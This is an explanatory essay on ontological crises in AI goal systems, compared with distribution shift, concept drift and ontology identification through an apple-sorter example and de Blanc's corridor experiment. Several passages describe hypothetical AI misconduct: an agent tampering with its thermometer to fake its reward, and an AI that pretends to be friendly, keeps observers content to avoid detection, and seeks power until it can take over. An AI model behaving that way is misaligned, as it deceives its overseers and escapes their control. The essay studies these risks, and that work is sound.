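# Ontological crises compared with distribution shift and ontology identification

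## Goals, models of the world, and what can change

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is defined in terms of one model of the world and the agent adopts another model that lacks those terms. De Blanc named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), while working at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Machine-learning researchers had already written extensively about a superficially similar problem, distribution shift, which is any difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. A third problem, ontology identification, is to find which parts of an AI's model correspond to the things that people's goals and questions are about. It later became the core of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the attempt to train a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers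 cannot check. How far these problems overlap also bears on whether ordinary experimental research would have identified ontological crises if the institute had never existed.

### Agents, utility functions and ontologies

De Blanc uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. One example is a machine on a packing line, with a camera, a conveyor belt and a gate, whose owner wants it to discard bruised apples.

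A utility function can express such a goal by giving each state of the world a number for how good it is. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. This agent prefers a 70% chance of chocolate to a certain vanilla, because 0.7 × 8 is 5.6, which is more than 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the rule this agent follows as the slogan of expected utility theory: "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

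Suppose the sorter's owner assigns a utility of 1 to packing a sound apple, −4 to packing a bruised one, and 0 to discarding either. If p is the probability that the apple on the belt is bruised, packing it has an expected utility of (1 − p) − 4p, which is 1 − 5p. The machine should therefore discard the apple whenever p is above one fifth, a rule that depends on what counts as "bruised".

To arrive at p, the machine needs a model of what is on the belt. The states, objects and features that the model uses to describe the belt are the model's ontology. The sorter's ontology might contain only apples, each with a size and a colour, and each either bruised or sound.

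Other fields use the word differently. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. Database and software engineers mean a published vocabulary. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, describes it as a set of classes, attributes and relations with definitions attached, which lets separate programs exchange data without misunderstanding. A shared list of apple defects could serve as one. Gruber adds that a program can use such a vocabulary in its messages without using the same terms to encode its own knowledge, so a sorter could print "bruised" on every receipt and compute with nothing of the kind. The sense that matters for ontological crises is the inner one, the terms in which the agent itself predicts and plans. (A second trap for anyone reading across fields: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* uses "concept drift" for programmers gradually changing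 what they mean by a symbol in their code. In machine learning the phrase has another meaning, which comes up below.)

### Inputs, labels and distributions

Engineers usually teach a computer to recognise bruises in pictures by collecting examples and letting a learning algorithm find the pattern, rather than writing a description by hand. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) describes each training example as a list of measurements, called the input, and a label that gives the right answer. Here the input is the colour values of a picture, and the label is "bruised" or "sound". The list of what gets measured is called the feature space.

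Bruises are hard to label early because they aren't visible at first. In *Early Apple Bruise Detection via Discrete Hyperspectral Signatures with SHAP-Guided Feature Selection*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dropped a small steel ball on 75 Fuji apples from heights of 10 to 25 centimetres and scanned the fruit within a few hours, while the skin still looked intact. They waited another ten hours before labelling the spots, so a "bruise" in their data is a spot that was hit and later visibly browned.

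The training distribution is how often each kind of picture occurs in such a collection and how often each kind goes with each label. The distribution in use is the same thing for the apples that come down the belt. Each can be written as a joint probability P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. P(X, Y) is the product of P(X), how common each input is, and P(Y|X), how probable each label is given the input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as any case in which the training and test distributions differ.

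### Five changes to an apple sorter

Suppose the orchard starts sending more green apples and nothing else changes. P(X) shifts, but the right label for any given picture stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which classifies shifts by the part of the joint probability that changes, calls this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Performance can drop sharply even though the right answers haven't changed, because the model was trained on few inputs like the ones it now gets.

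Liu and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They took bruise detectors trained only on Fuji apples and applied them, without adjustment, to another cultivar. They scored each detector by the overlap between the area it marked as bruised and the area a person had marked, where 1 is a perfect match. Their best model fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and a random forest, an older method that pools many decision trees, fell to 0.40. The test covered only one extra cultivar under laboratory conditions, and the change was probably not a pure covariate shift. Liu and colleagues point to differences in peel thickness and tissue structure, and those could make the same reading come from a bruise in one cultivar and from healthy flesh in another.

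Next, the buyer changes what counts as bruised. The USDA's *United States Standards for Grades of Apples* (2019) set limits by grade. For an apple three inches across, the top grade, U.S. Extra Fancy, rules out a bruise more than 1/8 inch (3.2 mm) deep. U.S. Fancy, one step down, allows up to 3/16 inch (4.8 mm), and U.S. Utility up to 3/8 inch. The standards also limit a bruise's width. An apple with a small bruise 4 mm deep is therefore a reject when the buyer orders Extra Fancy but acceptable when the buyer orders Fancy. The correct label has changed even though the apple and its picture are the same. This change in P(Y|X) is called concept drift in machine learning. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls it perhaps the hardest of the standard shifts to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what the learner was trying to estimate. In principle, the machine can adapt by learning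 from fresh examples labeled by someone who knows the new rule.

Replacing a colour camera with a sensor that reports chemistry changes the feature space. The old classifier expects colour values and now receives none, so it cannot run. There are still good reasons to buy such a sensor. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep spectral–spatial learning for robust bruise detection and internal damage estimation* that in the first day after an impact an apple is often brown inside with no visible change on the peel, so an ordinary colour camera misses the damage. Near-infrared sensors detect water and sugars instead.

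Zhou describes a remedy, using the example of forest sensors with dying batteries. If new sensors are installed shortly before the old ones fail, the period when both are working provides data for learning a map from each new reading to the corresponding old one. The old model can then run on translated inputs, alongside a new model trained directly on the new measurements. If there are no shared measurements and no period of overlap, the old model is no help and training has to start from scratch. For the apple sorter, the map would also lose whatever the camera could not see. When the chemistry shows a fresh bruise under clean skin, the map produces a picture of a sound apple, and the old classifier passes it.

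The machine's own model can also change while the apples, the buyer and the sensor stay the same. Over time, the machine adopts a finer model, in which an apple is a mass of cells, each with a wall that is whole or broken, some fluid, and some quantity of enzymes. The new model predicts better than the old one but has no variable for "bruise". The owner's rule still requires the machine to discard an apple when p is above one fifth, but the new model doesn't contain p. This is an ontological crisis, and attaching the old goal to the new model's terms is called utility rebinding.

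Biology offers more than one way to translate "bruised". Liu and colleagues describe an early bruise as broken cell walls, leaking fluid and enzymatic browning, so the machine could count broken walls or measure browning. The choice would make little difference on the training apples, because each spot labelled "bruised" had taken a blow and gone brown. But in a hypothetical cultivar with very little of the enzyme, a blow would burst the cells and leave the flesh pale, so the apple would count as bruised under one translation and sound under the other. The utility function cannot settle the question, because its author wrote it for a world in which apples were simply bruised or sound. The owner might have an opinion, or might never have thought about it.

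An ontological crisis can arise only in a machine whose goal refers to its own model of the world. A classifier that engineers keep retraining on labelled pictures will go on producing "bruised" or "sound" however its internal model changes, because it is trained to match the labels. That may be one reason why some standard lists of what can change leave out the machine's own model. Zhou names four things that can vary once a learning system leaves the laboratory: the classes, the features, the data distribution and the objective. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the same four. This is only one scheme and one later paper that uses it, so it is weak evidence about the whole field.

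Finally, suppose an inspector asks the machine whether the apple on the belt is bruised. The machine's model consists entirely of cells. That ontology may never have changed, and the machine's goal may be well defined because its owner wrote it in terms of cells from the start. The inspector still cannot get an answer until someone works out which facts about cells amount to what the inspector means by a bruise. This is the problem of ontology identification, and it arises because the person and the machine describe the same apple in different terms.

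The difficulty depends on what the inspector can check. Ryu and colleagues trained a network to find bruises on apples, then used its internal features to estimate how much brown flesh lay under the skin. The estimates matched the true areas fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.82. But to get correct answers for training the estimator, they had to cut apples open and measure the brown area. ELK is about the case where the inspector can't cut any apples open and so has little to check the machine's report against.

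### The institute, and what would count as getting there without it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) attributed the change to the sale of its annual conference to Singularity University and the risk of confusion between the two. In 2011, staff told Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the institute spent about $500,000 a year, and that de Blanc and two colleagues received room and board plus $1,500 a month. They said one of its main questions was how a program could keep its original goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. To study this, researchers had to start from a machine nobody had built and work back to the theory it would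 need. Researchers in empirical machine learning instead took an existing system, measured its errors on data held back from training, and compared it with rivals. A paper without such measurements had little chance at the main conferences. The institute did list empiricism among its values, but its research plan was to solve "open research problems in Friendly AI theory", with recruits from events such as the mathematics olympiads. Karnofsky pressed the staff to prove their insight with working products in some harmless area, such as speech recognition. They replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about how to build AI could work against their mission.

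The institute's plan described it as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling "AI friendliness" on its own, and that he did not particularly expect that to change. One can check this view, at least roughly, for the single problem of ontological crises by asking whether empirical machine-learning research would have reached the same problem without the institute.

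"Reached" can refer to three grades of convergence. The weakest is meeting the same difficulty, as when an engineer upgrades the sorter's software, finds that the discard rule refers to a quantity the new model does not have, and patches the rule by hand. Plenty of people could do that without ever thinking of it as a problem with a name. A stronger grade is stating the same formal problem, in which a utility function or some other goal assigns values to the states of one ontology, the agent now plans in another, and something has to determine the values there. The strongest is also reaching the same kind of remedy, a general procedure that translates the goal from the old terms into the new ones, so that nobody has to rewrite the rule at each upgrade.

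These grades need two cautions. Papers by researchers who had read the institute's work are weak evidence of what would have happened without it, however closely their problem matches. A paper can also offer a similar remedy without addressing the same problem. Zhou's map from new sensor readings to old ones resembles a translation between ontologies, but its purpose is to keep a classifier running, and it doesn't address what goals the machine should have. Such a match is some evidence, but weaker than a paper that starts from a goal whose terms are missing from the machine's new model of the world.

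## The 2011 paper on ontological crises

De Blanc introduces the problem with an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of that movement. Then the agent adopts a quantum ontology. Atoms aren't fundamental in quantum physics, or even clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may contain no reference to them. The agent can no longer evaluate its goal, because its model lacks the inputs.

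Physicists have a definition of temperature that works in quantum physics, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy. But people had to work it out and check it against what they already meant by hot and cold. De Blanc wants a systematic procedure for such translations. He reasons that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, so a useful agent has to be able to replace its ontology. But programmers can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology they understand, and they may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience. He therefore considers an agent whose programmers specify its goal in an ontology they understand, and which later upgrades that ontology.

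The idea goes back at least to 2009, when de Blanc discussed it with Roko Mijic, whom he thanks in the paper. The paper was public by 21 May 2011, the date given for a discussion thread about it in *Ontological Crisis*, an index of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. This is weaker evidence that he was first than it sounds, because Pärnpuu relied on Arbital, a site that Yudkowsky started, for much of the background.

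### Goals about percepts

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal refers only to its percepts, the data that arrive through its sensors. The set of possible data sequences stays the same however often the agent changes its view of what produces the data. De Blanc's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. As Pärnpuu describes it, AIXI receives two numbers at each time step, an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take its actions as input and output observations and rewards. It favours the programs that have predicted correctly so far, and it takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. One program might compute with atoms and another with quantum fields. AIXI can switch between them without a crisis because both output a reward number, and its goal concerns only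 that number.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People build an agent because they want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change. The agent may also manipulate whatever produces the signal. If the temperature agent's goal were to produce certain thermometer readings, it could put the thermometer in a small heated box and leave the room cold. He would rather write the desired change directly into the utility function, which exposes the agent to ontological crises.

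Defining the goal in terms of percepts also works only while the sensors stay the same. If the orchard replaces its colour camera with a chemical sensor, the set of possible percepts changes, and a goal written in colour values becomes undefined, as a goal written in atoms does when the machine's new model has no atoms. A separate reward channel would still work after the change, but only because someone outside the machine keeps deciding what reward to send.

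### Matching the states of two models

De Blanc's method applies to what he calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step, the agent acts and the model moves to a state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend only on that state.

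Matrices hold all these probabilities. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ (the x is a label, not a power). Each column of Tˣ corresponds to a starting state and lists the probability of the agent ending up in each state. The output matrix A also has a column for each state, listing the probability of each sensor reading there. A model with n states, m actions and s possible readings therefore needs m transition matrices of size n × n and one output matrix of size s × n.

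An agent's utility function U gives a number to each state of its old ontology, O₀, but the agent now believes that a new ontology, O₁, is more accurate. De Blanc proposes building a map φ from new states to old ones and valuing each new state by its old counterpart. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". This is one form of utility rebinding. The map runs from new to old because U is defined only on old states.

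A new state need not correspond to a single old state, so φ is stochastic and assigns each new state a probability distribution over old ones. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and with probability 0.3 to one worth 0, its utility is 7. Every new utility is a weighted average of old ones, so no new state can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower utility than the worst. An agent that discovers a kind of benefit or harm its programmers never imagined must still value it within the range they set.

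De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is the other with its states renamed, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

He grants that requirement 2 may seem irrelevant, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with an identical one, but it is a special case of requirement 3. He argues that requirement 3 matters because both ontologies model the same reality, so each should resemble reality and they should therefore resemble each other. This seems to be the weakest step in the paper. Two successful models must roughly agree about what the sensors will show, but their hidden states can be very different, as they are in classical and quantum models of a warm gas.

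Requirement 1 also has a drawback. The map pairs states by what the agent sees in them and where its actions lead, without using U. Suppose an owner wants a sealed crate to contain a real painting and not a copy, and the agent can never open the crate. The state with the real painting and the state with the copy look the same to the agent and respond identically to every action. A map that swapped them would fit equally well, so the agent might end up protecting the copy. ELK is about cases like this.

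To find φ, de Blanc needs a measure of how close it comes to being an isomorphism. Isomorphisms have inverses, so he adds a second map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it may not be a true inverse, and adjusts the two maps together. His measure combines bisimulation, from computer science, with Kullback–Leibler divergence, from information theory.

Bisimulation means that each model can simulate the other. To simulate an action in the new model using the old one, we translate the current state with φ, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This should give nearly the same result as applying the action directly in the new model, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to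 A₀.

Kullback–Leibler divergence gives "close" a number. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and Q is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. De Blanc computes it for each column of a matrix and adds up the results. He always treats the model's own matrix as the truth and the matrix obtained by going through the other model as the approximation, and he looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

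The formula he prints for that total contains a mistake. Its output terms compare A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ, and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹, whereas his prose calls for A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹. The printed products don't even exist in his own example, where φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so nobody could multiply them. The version that matches the prose is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

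His program produced a sensible result, so he probably made the slip while writing up the work, by copying the pattern of the transition terms.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested the criterion on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it tries to step past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others.

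The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that one might, at a stretch, send it to the cell just before the end because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would seem wrong.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. This method can get stuck, and it found several local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

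| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, the cells next to the ends also match up, and the new middle cell is split about evenly between the two old middle cells. (Its column adds up to 0.999 because of rounding.)

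The utility of a new cell is the sum of the entries in its column, each multiplied by the utility of the old cell in that row. For new cell 5 this is 0 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and for new cell 3 it is 0 × 0 + 0 × 0.503 + 0 × 0.496 + 1 × 0 = 0. The other three cells also come to 0, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the agent heads for the right end.

The second map, φ⁻¹, sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with probability 0.270 and to new cell 1 with probability 0.014. Old cell 3 goes to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with probability 0.283 and to new cell 1 with probability 0.001. The old end cells go to the new end cells.

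One term of the criterion covers a step right from new cell 2. Under the new model, the agent certainly lands in new cell 3. On the detour, φ maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, the step leads to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ assigns new cell 3 a probability of only 0.283. The penalty is −ln 0.283, or about 1.26. A step right from new cell 4 has no penalty, because the detour goes through old cell 3 to old cell 4 and from there to new cell 5 with certainty. For the printed maps, the terms of the corrected formula sum to about 6.9, of which the sensor terms contribute only about 0.02.

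The sensor terms are small because a good map has to avoid the heavy penalty for mispredicting what the agent sees. If φ sent new cell 5 to old cell 3, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end, but it actually sees the right end. The approximation would give probability zero to something that certainly happens, so the penalty would be infinite. A good map therefore has to send the new cell where the agent sees the right end to the old cell where it saw the right end.

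This example is easier than it looks because the goal assigns utility 1 only to the cell where the agent sees the right end. A goal about percepts, the approach de Blanc rejected, would therefore have produced the same behaviour without any map. A goal is a harder test when the sensors can't show whether it has been met. Suppose the goal had been to stand in old cell 2. The same φ gives the new cells utilities of (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the agent would go to new cell 2, one step from the left end. But old cell 2 was also two steps from the right end, and a programmer who had that in mind would want new cell 3. The map contains no information about what the programmer meant, much as the apple sorter had no basis for choosing between broken cell walls and browning.

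De Blanc also computes the product φφ⁻¹, which maps an old cell into the new model and back, to see how much information the round trip preserves. The paper lists the probability that old cell 3 comes back as old cell 1 as 0.137, but it should be 0.001. That is the result of multiplying the first row of φ, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), by the third column of φ⁻¹, (0.001, 0, 0.283, 0.715, 0), and it makes the probabilities in that column of the product add up to 1 instead of 1.136. The error doesn't affect the translated goal, which uses only φ.

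He describes both products as close to an identity matrix, which would represent a round trip that loses nothing. This is fair for φφ⁻¹, which maps the two middle cells back to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86, but generous for φ⁻¹φ, the trip from five cells to four and back. An agent that starts out certain it is in the middle cell ends up assigning that cell a probability of only 0.276, and about 0.36 to each of its neighbours. Some loss is inevitable on this trip because four states can't distinguish five cells.

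### The limits of the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of ontologies and is computationally intractable for large ones. The corridor example needed two maps with 20 entries each. A model of 30 on-off switches has about a billion states, and a map between two models of that size would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. The method also assumes the sensors and motors stay the same. He leaves others to handle replaced sensors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models, and to find efficient ways of matching large, structured ontologies.

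These limits rule out de Blanc's own opening example, since quantum physics is not a finite state model with a few cells. The corridor is also a mild crisis because the old and new ontologies are both made of cells in a row, whereas the agent that learned quantum physics no longer had atoms in its ontology at all. The paper states the general problem precisely but solves only a much easier case. De Blanc acknowledged this, writing that he hoped to open the book on ontological crises rather than close it.

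De Blanc also suggests two directions for later work. The first is to find out how people reinterpret their values when they go through ontological crises. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith, still wants to help the poor, and has to ground that goal in something other than the Bible. The second is to stop treating uncertainty about which model is correct as separate from uncertainty about which state the world is in. The programmer would then specify one large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. That is much closer to ordinary machine learning from labelled examples.

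### Objections to the map

The first readers were cautious. One of them, in the May 2011 LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, agreed that the problem was important but thought it involved so many hard philosophical questions that searching for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". This is a fair objection to the corridor example as a solution, but a less convincing objection to writing the example down, because a concrete method lets anyone see where it fails.

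Another reader in the thread asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric: D(P‖Q) usually differs from D(Q‖P). The reader wondered whether this would make an AI behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The paper does not discuss this, but the corrected formula stays the same if one swaps the two ontologies, along with φ and φ⁻¹, because the total includes the detours in both directions. However, the criterion does not guarantee that an agent that upgrades twice ends up with the same goal as one that moves straight to the final model. Even returning to the original model can blur a goal. If the agent with the goal of standing in old cell 2 translated that goal to five cells and back to four, it would value old cell 2 at 0.851 and old cell 3 at 0.142.

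Thomas Colthurst made a more developed criticism in 2013 and reposted it on LessWrong in October 2018. He had introduced himself on the forum earlier, when he said he was about to start a visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute.

Colthurst imagines a robot on a line that it believes has positions 0 to 9. It wants to reach the high end, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line has positions 0 to 99. Suppose φ divides each new position by ten and rounds down. Positions 90 to 99 all correspond to old position 9 and have a utility of 9. The new utility function stays flat for ten positions and then jumps by one, so a robot that reaches position 90 has no reason to continue. Colthurst thinks the robot would really want something smooth, like x/10.

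One reader replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the new utility is an average over a distribution and changes gradually if the distribution changes gradually from one position to the next. The corridor example supports this. If the agent had valued the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the printed φ would give the five new ones 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, with no flat stretch. In Colthurst's case, a map that split position 15 between old position 1 (64%) and old position 2 (36%), and treated the other positions similarly, would give a utility of x/11, which rises at every step.

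The reply shows that the staircase can be avoided, but it doesn't show that de Blanc's criterion would avoid it on a long line. If the robot can see the ends, as in the corridor, the sensor terms at least rule out Colthurst's φ, because it treats position 90 as the end of the line and the robot can see that it isn't. The result between the ends is less clear, because one step now covers a tenth of the old distance, and steps of different sizes are among the questions de Blanc left open.

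Colthurst's own remedy is to start with a prior over utility functions, a ranking of their plausibility before considering the case. The robot would choose the most plausible new function whose average, over all the new states that correspond to an old state, equals that old state's utility. (His x/10 misses this condition by 0.45 in each block of ten, but adding a constant to every utility changes no decision.) He calls the considerations behind the prior meta-preferences, and suggests three: states that one action can connect should have similar utilities, the utility function should respect any symmetry of the world that the robot's actions respect, and a short, fast program should be able to compute the function.

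He concedes that "meta-preferences" is only a name and doesn't say how to construct them. His best argument that something like them is necessary concerns risk. Suppose a programmer makes a robot risk-averse about one resource, so that it prefers a certain gain to an even chance of twice as much. The robot later discovers a second resource. Nothing in its old goal makes it risk-averse about the new resource, and there is no predetermined right answer about whether it should be. The stochastic φ can smooth the values between old states, but it can't provide an attitude toward risk that the programmer never specified.

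Colthurst also doubts that the agent needs to construct φ at all, because the evidence that leads a scientist to a new theory usually suggests how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and gave a rule for combining them. Pärnpuu makes a similar point with bridge laws, statements that link a term in one theory to a term in another, and thinks that the cases they cover, such as the molecular theory of heat, may be the easiest to solve. But Pärnpuu expects the move from subatomic to quantum physics, which is close to de Blanc's starting case, to need a wider understanding than a simple reduction provides. Even a good bridge law may cover only the situations in which both theories work.

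A different objection concerns which agents could have an ontological crisis at all. It came from a reader of a later post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose an agent's designers write its utility function in the same ontology as its prior, the set of hypotheses it starts with and their probabilities. The reader argued that such an agent can never abandon its ontology, because it has no hypotheses outside it. An agent that can think only in terms of atoms would become more and more confused by quantum experiments or, if its prior were rich enough, would find an elaborate arrangement of atoms that produces the same readings. Its utility function would still apply unchanged, though it might no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended.

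The objection is right about one design. An agent in an ontological crisis can't evaluate its goal, so its designers may notice that something is wrong. The agent in the objection can evaluate its goal, but only for a world that doesn't exist, so its designers may get no such warning. De Blanc's practical proposal falls between these two cases. He expects a real agent to spread its probability over many ontologies from the start, with a program translating the utility function into all of them before anyone turns the agent on. Such an agent would have a complete utility function and no crisis while running. Its designers would still face the difficulty of choosing φ, but in advance and only for the ontologies they had thought to include.

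### How bad a failed translation would be

Armstrong asked what would happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. His example is an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time and learns that time is relative. Depending on how its goal carried over, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. LessWrong dates his post to 13 October 2011, five months after the first discussion of the paper, and Pärnpuu reproduces his ranking:

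| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is completely scrambled, and it can't influence the result | Uncertain how likely | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can influence the result | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its utility function has a lot of added noise | Hard to detect | Maximal |
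| Its utility function has some added noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

He considers complete incomprehension very unlikely because the AI's own observations and deductions would probably have caused the crisis. He orders the rest mostly by whether people would notice. An AI with a bizarre new goal would still seek power and pretend to be friendly until it could take over, but the goal's strangeness might give it away. If the new goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, the AI is just as dangerous and much harder to catch. With only a little noise, some of the safety measures built into the goal might survive.

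Armstrong offers no experiments or formal model to support this ranking, and Pärnpuu calls it useful but in need of further development. The reader who had objected about priors also doubted that a bizarre goal would be easier to detect, because an AI as clever as a person would see that keeping human observers happy would help it whatever its goal was. A scrambled goal might therefore be as dangerous as a subtly altered one.

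The "low" rating drew the most criticism. Armstrong expected an AI that couldn't influence its own utility to become catatonic. The same reader thought it more likely to gather resources, either to find out whether it had some influence or to act on a tiny chance that it did. Another reader gave the example of an AI that cares only about moving one speck of dust on a distant planet, and only if the planet meets some very unlikely condition. It would still take over the universe in case the speck was there. Armstrong answered that he meant goals that are impossible to influence, not just very difficult, and that an action that helps in one unlikely world would do harm in another. A further reply was that an AI could never be certain that its goal was impossible to influence, since its own hardware might be faulty.

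Another commenter questioned the assumption that an AI without a working goal would stop. A complex AI might contain subsystems that pursue small goals, such as managing memory or improving code. The main goal normally constrains these subsystems, but if it became incoherent, they might keep running and end up controlling the whole machine. An AI with no coherent preferences also has no preference for shutting down safely, so the commenter concluded that its designers would have to build in that response beforehand.

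## The theory of changing data: concept drift and domain adaptation

De Blanc's last suggestion is to have an agent learn its goal from labelled examples, as a bruise detector learns from labelled pictures. Machine-learning researchers have studied for forty years how this kind of learning fails when the data change, and under what conditions a learner can recover without new labels.

### Three kinds of shift

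One can factor the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). The first product separates covariate shift, where only P(X) changes, from concept drift, where P(Y|X) changes. The second describes label shift, where the share of each label, P(Y), changes but the appearance of inputs with a given label, P(X|Y), does not. For example, suppose a classifier labels apples as bruised or unbruised. If pickers start handling the fruit more gently, fewer apples have bruises, but the bruises look the same as before.

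Label shift can still change the right decision about a particular picture. Suppose a faint mark appears on 30% of bruised apples and 5% of sound ones. If 10% of apples are bruised, the probability that a marked apple is bruised is 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.4. This is above the sorter's threshold of one fifth, so the sorter should discard the apple. If gentler handling cuts the bruised share to 2%, the probability falls to 0.11, and the sorter should pack the apple. P(Y|X) has changed even though "bruised" still means the same thing.

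Changes in P(Y|X) therefore include more than changes in what a label means. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls any change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift", and uses "concept drift" for both. In its example of real drift, the probability of an illness given certain symptoms changes, either because medical knowledge has advanced or because a new strain has emerged. The advance in knowledge could mean that doctors now define the illness differently, while the new strain is a change in the world, but both count as real drift because both change P(Y|X).

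### Tracking a concept that moves

The phrase "concept drift" goes back at least to *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986). Its example is a fox that has to revise its idea of prey because a rabbit's coat is brown in summer but not in winter. When a prediction fails, the fox can't immediately tell whether the rabbit was unusual or the season has changed.

Their program, STAGGER, began with simple descriptions such as "colour = red". It gave each description two weights, one for how much its presence raised the odds of a positive example and one for how much its absence lowered them. After a mistake, it tried joining descriptions with "and" or "or", or negating one, and it dropped any combination that did no better than its parts. If an established combination later began to fail, it went back to the parts.

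STAGGER could also extend its own vocabulary. Once it had learned a concept, it added that concept as an attribute to the description of later examples, which helped it learn about chess endgames. This is a small, safe change of ontology, because the program defined every new term using old ones and kept the old ones. Schlimmer and Granger assumed that someone had already divided the world into positive and negative examples.

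In the 1990s, Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat developed the FLORA programs, which learned from a window of recent examples. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues describe how one version monitored its own accuracy and adjusted the size of the window. A small window lets a program adapt quickly, while a large one gives better results when the data isn't changing.

After i examples, the Drift Detection Method (Gama and colleagues, 2004) computes p, the share the classifier has got wrong so far, and s = √(p(1 − p)/i), the standard deviation of that share. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a drift at p_min + 3s_min.

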